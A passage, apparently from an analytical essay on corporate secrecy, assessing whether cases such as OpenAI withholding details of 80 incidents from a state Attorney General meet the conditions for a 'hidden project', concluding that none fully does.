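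| The company gave a regulator a total but withheld the details | The state's account of the 80 incidents | A court order to produce the records |

On the public evidence, none of these examples fully meets the conditions for a hidden project. In the wiki episode, it is unclear who had a legal right to be told at the time, and the leaders' reasons for staying silent are disputed. The subpoena gave the state a right to at least some of the information about the 80 incidents. OpenAI openly refused to give the details, which may be unlawful, but it did not hide that the incidents existed. Because it reported 80 incidents rather than only 27, the Attorney General knows what to ask a judge for.
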